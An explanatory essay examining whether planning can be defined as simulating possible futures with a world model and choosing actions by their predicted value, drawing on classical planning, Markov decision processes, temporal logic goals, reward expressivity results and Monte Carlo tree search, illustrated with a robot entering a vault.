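# Can planning be defined as imagining futures and choosing actions toward a goal?

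## What does it mean to plan by imagining futures and choosing actions?

Planning is working out what to do before doing it. Psychologists study how people plan, AI researchers build machines that plan, and philosophers dispute how planning relates to intention. A definition found in all three fields, with slightly different wording, is that to plan is to predict the results of possible courses of action and choose one based on those predictions. A traveller who imagines driving on the motorway at rush hour, then imagines taking the train, and buys a train ticket has planned in this sense. This can be called the "simulate-and-select definition" because it consists entirely of a simulation followed by a choice.

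### Three published versions

In February 2026, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues reviewed cognitive science research on how people think several steps ahead. The glossary of their paper, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, defines planning as making a decision by "mentally simulating the future consequences" of the available courses of action and taking whichever one "maximizes expected value". Expected value is the average of how good each possible result would be, weighted by how probable it is.

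Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar gave a version a few years earlier in "P₂B: Plan to P₂B Better", a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. It comes from agent foundations, the theoretical study of what makes something an agent. In their central case, a planner goes through the available actions, imagines what each would probably lead to, judges how good that would be, and picks the best one. They also count rules of thumb that produce similar results, and they include carrying out the plan. In ordinary speech, planning doesn't include carrying out the plan, since someone can plan a holiday and never take it.

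David Barack and Daniel Burnston give the most recent version of this view in *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP, 2026). They draw on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward what to do. Some of these programs also learn how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. They can then use those probabilities to simulate a series of actions and calculate what each would be worth, without carrying any of them out. Barack and Burnston accordingly claim that planning "is simulation of outcomes from future decisions using a model of the environment." They direct this claim against the philosopher Michael Bratman, who ties planning to intention.

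These authors all agree that planning involves prediction, but they disagree about choice. Kuperwajs and colleagues require the best option, while Kokotajlo and Kumar, where they put it briefly, require only actions with good predicted consequences. Barack and Burnston's thesis does not mention choosing, although they add that decision making is part of planning because of what happens during simulation. The difference affects what counts as planning. A traveller who considers the train, sees that it would arrive in time and looks no further has not maximised anything, but it would be odd to deny that she planned. The looser phrase, "choosing by the predictions", is therefore the better one to test.

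Other definitions leave simulation out. LessWrong's index entry for its posts on planning describes it as "identifying a sequence of actions for realizing a goal", without saying how to identify the sequence. *Planning with Brain-inspired AI* (Arakawa, 2020) also defines planning by its product, a series of actions that fits the goal and the present situation, but adds that the planner produces it "in the mind" before moving, instead of by trial and error in the world. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use the word even more broadly. In *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, they count as planning any computation that starts from a model and produces or improves a rule for acting. They also note that different fields use the word differently.

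Some definitions of planning specify what it produces, while the simulate-and-select definition specifies how it happens. Under this definition, two machines could print the same list of steps even though only one of them planned. That makes the definition harder to check from the outside, but also more informative if it is right.

The idea predates these texts. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" in its head of the outside world and its own possible actions could test alternatives there, choose the best and prepare for situations before they arose. For example, an engineer who can design a bridge in thought need not build several and send a train over each. Using a model is cheaper and faster, and Craik pointed out that shipbuilders designed the *Queen Mary* with a model in a tank for the same reasons.

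For Craik, a model has to work the way the original works in the respects that matter at the time, but it need not look like the original. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was an arrangement of pulleys and levers that looked nothing like the sea, but it added up oscillations of different frequencies into one that rose and fell with the tide. Imagining, in this definition of planning, therefore doesn't require mental pictures, since a column of numbers can serve as the model if it changes in step with the world.

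### States, actions and world models

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a robot is standing in a corridor and has to enter a vault behind a shut door. A key hangs on a hook beside the robot.

A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment: where the key is, whether the door is open, and where the robot is. An *action* is something the robot can do that may change the state. This robot has three actions: taking the key, opening the door, and entering the vault. A *goal state* is a state that counts as success. Here, that is any state in which the robot is inside the vault.

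A *world model* is anything that predicts what follows if the robot takes a given action in a given state. It may be a table, a set of equations or a neural network. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, add the condition that the model can be queried about any state and any action, in any order. Once the robot has opened the door in the real world, it has to continue from there, but with a model it can go back to the shut door and try something else as often as it likes. Moerland and colleagues call this reversible access and liken it to the way people plan in their heads.

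Models also differ in how much information they provide. Sutton and Barto give the example of summing a dozen dice. A *distribution model* gives every possible sum, from 12 to 72, with its probability. A *sample model* simulates one throw and gives its sum. A distribution model can also be used to generate samples, but a sample model is often much easier to build, and many planners use only a sample model and sample from it repeatedly.

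*Simulation* means running a world model forward from a state to predict a future, without acting. The *horizon* is the number of future steps the planner takes into account. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation: if you don't have the key, take it; if you have the key and the door is shut, open the door; if the door is open, go in. A fixed list of steps is cruder than a policy because it continues regardless of what happens along the way.

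### The classical planning problem

Automated planning, the branch of AI that builds general-purpose planners, has a standard way of writing such a task down. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, set it out in the STRIPS format, whose name comes from a planning program of the 1970s. A task has four components,

$$\mathcal{P} = \langle F, A, I, G \rangle,$$

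where $F$ is the set of facts that can be true or false, $A$ the set of actions, $I$ the facts true at the start and $G$ the facts that must be true at the end. A state $s$ is the set of facts true at a given moment. It is a goal state if it contains everything in $G$, whatever else it contains. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. For the robot:

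| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take key | key on hook | robot has key | key on hook |
| Open door | robot has key, door shut | door open | door shut |
| Enter vault | door open, robot in corridor | robot in vault | robot in corridor |

The initial state contains "key on hook", "door shut" and "robot in corridor", and $G$ contains the single fact "robot in vault". To find the state after an action, strike out what the action deletes and write in what it adds:

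$$\text{result}(s,a) = (s \setminus \text{DEL}(a)) \cup \text{ADD}(a).$$

A *plan* is a sequence of actions that ends in a state containing $G$ and in which each action's preconditions hold when it is applied. If actions have costs, the cost of a plan is the sum of its actions' costs, and a plan with the lowest possible cost is optimal.

The result function is a world model, and applying it to one action after another is simulation. But choosing the best plan is optional here, since any sequence of actions that reaches the goal solves the task, even one found by a lucky guess. The formalism defines the problem and what counts as a solution, but not how a planner finds one.

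It also assumes that someone has fully specified the facts, actions and goal beforehand, and that each action has exactly one result. Pozanco and colleagues find these assumptions suitable for games with fixed rules but too rigid for much else. For instance, a car that meets a roadblock may do well to park further from its destination than the original goal allowed.

### The Markov decision process

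Actions can fail by chance, as when a gripper slips or a lock jams. To account for this, researchers in planning and reinforcement learning use the *Markov decision process*, which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. In the notation of Moerland and colleagues, it consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition function $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, a reward function $\mathcal{R}(s,a,s')$ that assigns a number to each step, a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a probability for each starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that matters.

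The rewards along one run through the process add up to its *return*,

$$J_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}.$$

The discount $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now, and at $\gamma = 1$ it counts in full. A discount below 1 therefore acts as a soft horizon, unlike a cut-off at $K$, which is a hard horizon because it excludes all rewards beyond that point.

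Goals can be expressed as rewards by giving every step a negative reward and ending the process at the goal. The agent then earns the highest return by reaching the goal with the smallest total penalty. Moerland and colleagues note that planning researchers commonly work with this special case, the stochastic shortest path problem. Expressing rewards as goals is harder, because rewards can represent preferences that have no end point.

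The main change when a planner faces chance is that the solution becomes a policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions. ICAPS's *Developments in Model-Based* (2020), a set of summer-school slides from the field's main conference, explains why with the example of solitaire, where a player has to see which card has come up before choosing well.

The robot example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that taking the key and opening the door each fail one time in five, that a failure changes nothing else, and that the robot has four steps. The best fixed lists use the spare step to repeat one of these two actions. "Take, take, open, enter" succeeds with probability 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.768, and "take, open, open, enter" does equally well. With the policy described earlier, the robot repeats whichever action has just failed, so it reaches the vault unless it fails twice, which gives a success probability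 of 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128 = 0.896. Fixed lists do worse because the spare step has to be assigned before anyone knows which action will need it.

### The definition as a formula

Where each action has one predictable result, the simulate-and-select definition in its strict, maximising form comes to this:

$$(a_1^*, \dots, a_H^*) = \underset{a_1, \dots, a_H}{\arg\max}\; V(\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_H), \qquad \hat{s}_t = M(\hat{s}_{t-1}, a_t), \quad \hat{s}_0 = s.$$

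Here $s$ is the present state, $H$ the horizon and $M$ the world model. The hats mark predicted states, $V$ measures how good a predicted future is, and "arg max" stands for whichever choice makes the quantity after it largest. In words: run every sequence of $H$ actions through the model and take the one whose predicted future is worth most. Under uncertainty the choice falls on a policy, and an expectation $\mathbb{E}$ replaces the single future:

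$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{M,\pi}\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_k \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

If all that matters is whether the robot reaches the goal, futures in which it does are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. The expected value of a policy is then its probability of success.

The values in both formulas are predictions, which can be wrong. Sutton and Barto describe an experiment in which programs learn a model of a maze as they move through it and use that model to plan. The programs first settled on a path around the left of a barrier. After 3,000 steps a shorter path opened on the right, and two of the three programs never took it. Their models contained no shortcut, so the more they planned, the less likely they were to stray to the right and find one. These two programs were still planning, but they planned poorly because their models were wrong.

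### Four parts

Planning by this formula requires four components. A *generator* proposes courses of action, a *simulator* predicts where each would lead, an *evaluator* scores each prediction, and a *selector* uses the scores to choose a course of action.

Engineers describe their systems in much the same terms. In *Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey of AI for machines that act in the physical world, planning consists of proposing actions, predicting their consequences and ranking them against objectives and constraints. *Thoughts-as-Planning* (2026) applies these steps to an unusual "world", a chain of written reasoning, where an action is an edit to the text. The program generates $K$ candidate edits. A learned model simulates $H$ steps ahead from each one, a second component predicts the reward of the final state, and the program makes the edit with the highest predicted reward. Because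 only the final state is scored, an edit isn't penalized for making the text temporarily worse if the end result is good.

Any of the four can take other forms. When *Thoughts-as-Planning* explores, it selects a candidate at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(\hat{R}/\tau)$, where $\hat{R}$ is the candidate's predicted reward and $\tau$ is a "temperature". If two candidates score 2 and 1, the better one is chosen about 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always at 0.1. Predictions can therefore influence a choice to different degrees, and always choosing the candidate with the highest predicted reward is the limiting case.

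Generators vary even more. Another survey from the same month and with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), covers PlaNet, which starts without a list of candidates. PlaNet draws action sequences at random, keeps those with high predicted returns, fits a bell curve to them and draws again from the curve, so each round of simulation shapes the next round of candidates. The evaluator can be a comparison with an image, as in V-JEPA 2-AC, whose user supplies a picture of the goal. After acting, the planners in this group also plan again from new observations, and may discard most of the sequence they have just chosen.

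Simulation has to account for ignorance as well as chance. If the robot doesn't know whether the key is on the hook or in a drawer, a planner can simulate each candidate from both starting points and compare the results. Some systems keep several models with different dynamics and run the candidates through all of them. *Physical AI* warns that copies of a model that share a bias will agree with one another, so their agreement is not evidence that they are correct.

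Arakawa divides planning differently, into representation, evaluation and search. He treats simulation as part of representation and adds memory and attention as further requirements. The disagreement is mild, because a brain needs memory and attention to carry out the four parts, but a machine that met that need in some other way would still be planning.

### Twenty-seven futures

The robot example is small enough to write out in full. Suppose that no action fails by chance, that an action whose preconditions don't hold leaves the state unchanged, and that the horizon is three steps. The robot has three choices at each step, so there are nine possible histories after two steps and 27 after three. The generator lists all 27 sequences, and the simulator starts each one from the corridor, with the key on the hook and the door shut.

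| First two actions | Predicted state after them | Third action that reaches the vault |
|---|---|---|
| take, take | has key, door shut | none |
| take, open | has key, door open | enter |
| take, enter | has key, door shut | none |
| open, take | has key, door shut | none |
| open, open | no key, door shut | none |
| open, enter | no key, door shut | none |
| enter, take | has key, door shut | none |
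| enter, open | no key, door shut | none |
| enter, enter | no key, door shut | none |

Of the 27 sequences, 8 end without the key, 12 end with the key and a shut door, 6 end at an open door with the robot still outside, and 1 ends in the vault. The evaluator gives that one a score of 1 and the others 0. The selector returns "take, open, enter" before the robot has moved.

Taking the key doesn't put the robot in the vault, so scoring actions one at a time by whether they do would give the robot no reason to take it. The key is useful because it lets the robot enter the vault two steps later. With a horizon of two, all nine sequences score 0, and the selector has no basis for choosing among them. A different evaluator could fix this, for example by giving half a point for an open door. But someone would then have to know beforehand that an open door is a good sign, which the planner could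 otherwise work out by looking further ahead.

### How the number of futures grows

Choosing among $K$ options at each of $N$ steps gives $K^N$ possible sequences. With three options, ten steps give 59,049 sequences and twenty give about 3.5 billion. A computer that simulates a million sequences a second would need just under an hour for twenty steps and six and a half years for thirty. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, this growth is why no human or machine can evaluate every sequence in a sizable problem, and much of the research they review examines how people plan without doing so.

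There is some relief in the fact that many sequences pass through the same states. The robot's 27 futures visit only four: the start, key in hand, door open, and inside the vault. Whatever can follow from a state is the same however the robot got there, so a planner can work out a value for it once and reuse it. The Bellman equation expresses this by defining the value of an action in terms of the values of the actions after it:

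$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\mathcal{R}(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\!\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]\right].$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for entering the vault, the discount is 0.9, and the robot follows the best policy, then entering through the open door is worth 1, opening the door with the key in hand is worth 0.9, and taking the key at the start is worth 0.81. Computing the action values takes nine model predictions, one for each of the three actions in each of the three states outside the vault, while simulating all 27 three-action sequences separately takes 81.

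But the number of states also grows quickly. A task with thirty independent facts, each true or false, has over a billion states, and a household robot would have to keep track of far more than thirty facts. In practice, then, "arg max" ranges only over the candidates that the generator produced, and the planner picks the best of those. If "take, open, enter" is not among them, the robot won't get into the vault, even if it simulates every candidate accurately and scores them all fairly.

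### Two tests for the definition

One way a definition made of parts can fail is by requiring something that planning can do without. We can test for this by looking for a clear case of planning that lacks the generator, the simulator, the evaluator or the selector. For example, a robot whose builder stored "take, open, enter" in its memory would reach the vault as reliably as the robot that ran 27 simulations, without simulating anything. If this robot plans, then planning doesn't require simulation. But perhaps it is only carrying out a plan its builder made earlier.

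The definition may instead be too broad, so that something could have all four parts and still not plan. A robot might run its simulations, pick the best sequence of actions, and lose all record of it a moment later, before taking the key. It would meet every condition in the definition, but it is less clear whether it ever had a plan.

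## Must planning aim at a goal state?

Definitions of planning often say that the planner chooses actions "toward a goal". In classical planning, a goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end, such as "robot in vault". Taken literally, this requirement would exclude some clear cases of planning. A diabetic who arranges her week so that she never runs out of insulin is planning, although there is no moment at which she has finished. So is a shopkeeper working out which stock will bring in the most money over the year.

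A planner's aim can take at least four forms. It may be a state to reach or a state to maintain, which *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls transient and invariant goals. An autonomous car can drop its destination once it arrives, but it has to respect safety constraints for the whole drive. It needs both kinds of goal, because a car that stayed parked would meet every safety constraint. The aim may also be a sum of rewards along the way, like the shopkeeper's profit, or a condition on the whole sequence of events.

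Whether a promise is kept often depends on the history of events, not only on the final state. Suppose the robot has promised to ring the vault's owner before opening the door. If it opens the door first and rings afterwards, it breaks the promise, but the same facts are true at the end as if it had kept it: the owner has had her call, the door is open and the robot is in the vault. A goal made up of those facts is therefore met whether or not the robot kept its promise.

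### Writing down an order of events

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for conditions on a sequence of states. Pistore and Vardi (2007), in *The Planning Spectrum*, use it to write planning goals. It adds a few operators to the usual "and" ($\wedge$) and "not" ($\neg$):

| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{X}\,q$ | $q$ is true at the next step |
| $\mathbf{F}\,q$ | $q$ is true now or at some later step |
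| $\mathbf{G}\,q$ | $q$ is true now and at every later step |
| $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ | $q$ is true at some step, and $p$ is true at every step before it |

An ordinary goal state is then written $\mathbf{F}(\text{in vault})$, and a state to maintain is written $\mathbf{G}(\text{battery charged})$. The combination $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,q$ requires that $q$ eventually become true and stay true. The robot's promise becomes $(\neg\,\text{door open})\,\mathbf{U}\,(\text{owner called})$. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses goals of this kind in a theorem about agents that can achieve many of them.

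It is easy to write the wrong formula. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, gives the example of $\mathbf{F}(k \wedge \mathbf{F} f)$, where $k$ means that a robot is at the kitchen and $f$ that it is at the fridge. A robot that visits the fridge, then the kitchen, then the fridge again satisfies this formula, even though the formula looks like "go to the kitchen, then the fridge". Forbidding the early visit requires something like $\big((\neg f)\,\mathbf{U}\,(k \wedge \neg f)\big) \wedge \mathbf{F} f$.

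Quartey also describes how to turn such formulas into automata, small machines that keep track of progress. An automaton for the promise would start in "waiting", move to "kept" if the call comes while the door is shut, and move to "broken" if the door opens first. A planner can add this record to the state of the world and then aim for "in vault, promise kept", which is an ordinary goal state. This weakens the objection to goal states, because a state that includes enough memory can express an order of events. But the method works only if we can tell after a finite run whether the robot has succeeded. If the aim is never to open the door, we can't, because however long the robot has gone without opening it, it could still do so later.

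When actions can fail, we must also decide which of the possible histories have to satisfy the formula. Pistore and Vardi call a plan strong if all of them do and weak if at least one does. A robot whose gripper sometimes slips has no strong plan for entering the vault, since it might drop the key every time, while a weak plan may need a lot of luck. A strong cyclic plan, such as "keep trying to take the key until you have it", lies in between because success is still possible whatever has gone wrong so far. Pistore and Vardi considered every way of alternating between outcomes that hinder the plan and outcomes that help it, and found only eight distinct strengths of plan. When the goal is to reach a state, these reduce to the three above.

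### Goal states as all-or-nothing values

A goal state is a special case of a value function, the one that gives 1 to success and 0 to failure, so that a plan's expected value is its probability of success. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, consider any pair of values, a high one $u_1$ for success and a low one $u_0$ for failure. The expected utility of a plan $P$ with goal $G$ is then

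$$EU(P) = u_0 + (u_1 - u_0)\,\Pr(G \mid P),$$

so the plan most likely to succeed always has the highest expected utility. They show that no other kind of utility function guarantees this. Once some successes are better than others, a plan that will probably bring a poor success can be worse than one that is slightly less likely to bring a good one.

Now suppose the vault has a window. The robot has time for only one attempt to get in. It loses some amount for trying, whether or not it succeeds, and gains 10 if it does.

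| Route | Probability of success | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4 |
| Window | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 |

A planner that maximises the probability of reaching the goal state takes the key, while one that maximises expected value takes the window. The key route costs 3 more and adds 0.2 to the chance of success, so it is better only if getting in is worth more than 15. If getting in is worth less than about 1.7, the robot should stay in the corridor, but a planner given only a goal state would never choose that. Using cost only to break ties wouldn't help much, because the robot would still choose a much higher-cost route for a tiny improvement in its chances.

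Ignoring cost can be useful when some states leave no chance of reaching the goal, as in the tasks studied in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012). Suppose every policy risks snapping the key in the lock, and each step after that still costs something. The expected cost of reaching the vault is then infinite under every policy, so cost can't be used to rank them, but the probability of success can.

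An all-or-nothing goal also gives no credit for partial success. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of someone who has to fetch three books from the library and should bring two if the third is out. Planners can handle such cases by treating each book as optional. In the *Net Benefit Satisficing track* of an ICAPS planning competition, the objective is the total utility of the goals achieved minus the total cost of the actions.

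Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, keep goals but define them more modestly, as things the agent prefers to their opposites *if everything else is equal*. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Some outcomes with bananas are still worse than many without, because having them may come with a long wait, poor fruit or a fall on a peel. Being in the vault is still a goal of the robot's in this sense, but it doesn't settle the choice of route, because the routes also differ in cost.

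Goals still have practical advantages. A planner can use a goal to determine which effects matter and when to stop. Haddawy and Hanks found 67 papers with clearly defined planning algorithms at three conferences in the 1990s, and 55 of those papers defined success simply as reaching the goal.

### What rewards leave out

Rewards can account for costs and partial success. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* makes the much stronger claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of rewards received along the way, where each reward is a single number. Whether this is true depends on what is allowed to determine the reward.

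Suppose a patrolling robot passes two junctions, and its owner wants it to take the same side at both but doesn't care which. "Left, left" and "right, right" are acceptable, but "left, right" and "right, left" are not. If each reward depends only on the junction and the side taken there, the two acceptable routes together earn exactly as much as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair includes every possible turn once. The acceptable routes therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the latest step.

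Memory solves the problem here too. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between whole histories. If these satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, there is a utility $u$ for each history, and the reward for a new step $t$ after history $h$ can be the change it makes,

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating them may require remembering all of it. Bowling and colleagues need a further axiom to get a reward based only on the latest step. Roughly, if one future is better than another, putting the same first step before both may shrink the difference but must not reverse it. The patrol breaks this axiom because going left at the first junction makes left the better choice at the second, and going right makes left the worse choice.

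LTL has the opposite weakness. It can describe a whole history, but a history either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so a formula about getting into the vault can't weigh the window's lower cost against its lower chance of success. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying objectives. They proved that LTL, long-run average reward and rewards controlled by an automaton can each express a task that the other two can't. They also doubt that any of the most expressive methods is practical to optimise in general.

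In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat such methods as different languages for expressing goals. In the account they develop most fully, a goal's meaning is a preference ordering over policies, and rewards are one way to express that ordering. Rewards can express it badly. For example, if a marathon runner gets a reward whenever she beats the previous day's time, and no penalty for slowing down, she earns the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and then improving.

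### Optimal and good enough

None of this requires the planner to find the best plan. An *optimal* planner must find one, while a *satisficing* planner may stop at a plan that is good enough. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea in the 1950s, called the threshold for "good enough" an aspiration level. In the vault example, if the robot's aspiration level is an expected value of 3, it can take whichever route it considers first. If the level is 4.5, only the window is good enough, and if it is 6, the robot has to think of another route or lower the level.

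AI planning researchers use "satisficing" a little differently from Simon. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2019) describes a satisficing track in which planners look for as good a plan as they can find, without having to find the best. Simon's idea is closer to the competition's cost-bounded track, where any plan below a given cost will do. A bare goal state also works like an aspiration level, because every future that reaches it counts as good enough.

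### Ngo's goal-models

The aims discussed so far are ways of sorting or scoring futures. Richard Ngo thinks this is a poor fit for many human goals. In *On Goal-Models*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, he suggests replacing utility functions with *goal-models*, which are like world models except that they represent how the agent wants the world to be. He calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they score every possible world, usually from simple features such as how much people consume. He calls goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect who wants to build a great cathedral may know in detail how its parts should fit together without knowing how to score two lesser cathedrals or what gamble between them she would accept.

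Ngo compares the pursuit of such a goal to a rocket locked onto a target. The rocket doesn't calculate how bad each possible miss would be; it keeps checking its course and correcting it. A chief executive may steer a company in much the same way. But a high school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from the goal to steer towards it, and first has to choose between plans according to how likely each is to work. (Ngo suspects that people choose their goals, in turn, to maintain an identity.)

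Ngo himself calls the idea inchoate. His examples also suggest that goal-models are most useful where there is the least simulate-and-select planning. The rocket corrects errors without comparing futures, while the student, who does compare them, needs at least rough probabilities. The architect is a better case for Ngo because she works by imagining. She may see that a change would bring her design closer to her ideal and choose it for that reason, without having a number for either version. The definition should therefore allow the evaluator to make partial comparisons. The axioms Bowling and colleagues use require much more, including a ranking of every pair of outcomes.

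### When any behaviour has an aim

"Choosing by some standard applied to whole predicted histories" covers all four kinds of aim. The strict formula for the simulate-and-select definition comes close to this, because its $V$ takes every predicted state, not just the last one. $V$ would also need to take the actions where they matter, and with a finite horizon it can only check that a state lasts until the horizon.

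Such a broad standard is a problem because any behaviour meets some version of it, as Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. Shah notes that utility functions over single states of the world are more informative about behaviour, but can't capture everything people care about.

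Having an aim is not enough to distinguish planning. Writers on AI alignment often define a goal as a world-state that an agent tries to achieve. A goal-directed agent may represent that state internally, compare it with the present and make a plan to reach it. But these writers also allow for implicit goal-directedness, in which an agent's policy reliably leads to a state that the agent doesn't represent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with both behavioural definitions and those based on internal mechanisms.

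The internal representation is the part of the forum definition worth keeping, although it need not represent a world-state. To plan, a system has to hold some standard and use it to choose between the futures it predicts. The twitching robot doesn't do this, because its utility function exists only in an observer's description. Decision transformers, which one reader brought up in reply to Ngo, come closer. They learn to predict records of, for example, people playing a video game. Given that the player wins, they predict the player's next action and take it. They often play decently, but they don't reliably pick the action most likely to win. They have a goal and act on it, but they don't plan in the simulate-and-select sense unless they also compare the futures that different actions would bring.

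## How does planning differ from search?

Researchers often treat planning and search as the same thing. Moerland and colleagues introduce their subject as "planning (also known as search)". In *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, Sutton and Barto describe the kind of planning they study as a search through states for a path to a goal or for the best policy. Arakawa uses the words differently but says that every planner has to search.

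Planning is better thought of as a kind of problem, and search as a way of solving problems. The problem in planning is to decide what to do, given what each action would bring about. Search means going through candidates until one passes a test or scores well, and the candidates need not involve the future. Someone who pencils a 5 into a Sudoku grid and erases it after reaching a contradiction is searching for a solution the grid had before she started. A program that looks for a mathematical proof is also searching, though the lines of a proof are connected by logic rather than by time.

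You could formally write Sudoku as a classical planning task, with half-filled grids as states and pencilling in a 5 as an action. But the order in which the solver fills the squares doesn't matter, and the solver can forget it once the grid is full. With a Rubik's Cube, which Geffner (2013) counts among planning problems in *Computational Models of Planning*, we already know what the finished cube looks like, and the answer is the sequence of turns.

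A planner can also plan without searching. Blocks World is a standard test problem in which a planner has to rearrange towers of blocks, one block at a time. Bylander (1994) points out in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that you can always put all the blocks on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This never leads to a dead end, so the planner never has to go back and try something else. The plan may be longer than necessary. Kautz (2006) notes in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability* that finding the shortest plan in Blocks World is hard, while finding one at most twice as long is easy. Bylander's method stays within that limit if the planner leaves alone any block that is already in its final place with everything beneath it also in place. Every other block has to move at least once, and this method moves it at most twice.

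### Searching forward

A forward search starts from the present state and uses the model to find the states that each available action would lead to. It then picks one of those states and does the same again, so the possible futures branch out like a tree. Programs differ in which state they pick next. Dijkstra's algorithm always picks the one with the shortest route from the start, so when it picks a goal state, there is no shorter route to a goal.

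This fits the simulate-and-select definition well, but it means working through every state that is cheaper to reach than the goal, which is hopeless in a game like Go. Monte Carlo tree search samples futures instead. According to Moerland and colleagues, it needs only a sample model, which gives one possible outcome at a time. It repeats four steps for as long as time allows:

1. Start at the present state and follow the tree built so far, taking the action with the highest score at each state.
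2. On reaching a state that isn't in the tree, add it.
3. Play on from there with quick or random moves until the end, or estimate how good the state is.
4. Go back along the path and update the average result and the number of tries for each action taken.

When time runs out, the program typically takes the action it has tried most often from the current state. After observing the result, it searches again.

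In UCT, a popular version that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, the score of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ is the average result of the action so far, $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has passed through the state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried the action there, and $c$ is a constant. Actions the search has rarely tried get a large bonus.

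The robot's choice between the key and the window shows what the bonus does. The key has a cost of 4 and an expected value of 4, while the window has a cost of 1 and an expected value of 5. Getting in is again worth 10, but the program isn't given the chances of success and can only sample from a simulator. Suppose it simulates each route ten times, and the key works nine times and the window five. The averages are then 5 for the key and 4 for the window, which wrongly ranks the key first. With $c = 2$, the key scores 6.1 and the window 5.1, so the program continues with the key. If the key works in seven of its next ten simulations, its average falls to 4 and its score to 4.8, while the window's score rises to 5.2 because its bonus has grown. The program then returns to the window, where more simulations can correct the ranking.

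Monte Carlo tree search has all four parts of the definition. It uses scores to decide which actions to try, simulates them with a model, evaluates them by their average results, and then chooses one. Like every practical planner, it doesn't examine every possible future.

### Working back from the goal

A planner can search forwards, or it can start at the goal and work backwards. UW CSE, the computer science department of the University of Washington, calls these progression planning and regression planning in its course slides.

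A regression planner keeps a set $W$ of wanted facts, which at first is just the goal. It looks for an action that would add at least one of these facts and delete none of them. It then works out which facts would have to hold before that action:

$$\text{regress}(W,a) = (W \setminus \text{ADD}(a)) \cup \text{PRE}(a),$$

where $\text{PRE}(a)$ is the set of the action's preconditions. For the robot in the corridor, this gives:

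| Wanted facts | Action that adds one of them | Facts wanted before the action |
|---|---|---|
| robot in vault | enter vault | door open, robot in corridor |
| door open, robot in corridor | open door | robot has key, door shut, robot in corridor |
| robot has key, door shut, robot in corridor | take key | key on hook, door shut, robot in corridor |

The facts at the bottom right are all true at the start, so the planner can stop and read its actions from the bottom up: take, open, enter.

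The planner worked out what entering the vault requires, then what opening the door requires. It never worked out what would happen if the robot took the key. It also used partial descriptions of states, since "door open, robot in corridor" leaves out everything else, including where the key is. This can save a lot of work. If a hundred umbrellas were hanging beside the key, a forward search without guidance would consider taking each of them, and the umbrellas alone would give it $2^{100}$ combinations to track. A regression planner would ignore them, because taking an umbrella doesn't add a wanted fact. But it can waste time on sets of facts that could never be true together, such as the key being both on the hook and in the robot's hand. A planner can also search from both ends until the two searches meet, and the planning of at least one trained neural network resembles this.

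Regression requires more than a world model that predicts the result of a given action in a given state. UW CSE notes that regression is possible because the descriptions of the actions contain enough information. The robot's planner can look up which action adds "robot in vault". A neural network that predicts the next image from a robot's camera is also a world model, but there may be no easy way to use it to find which actions would produce a given image.

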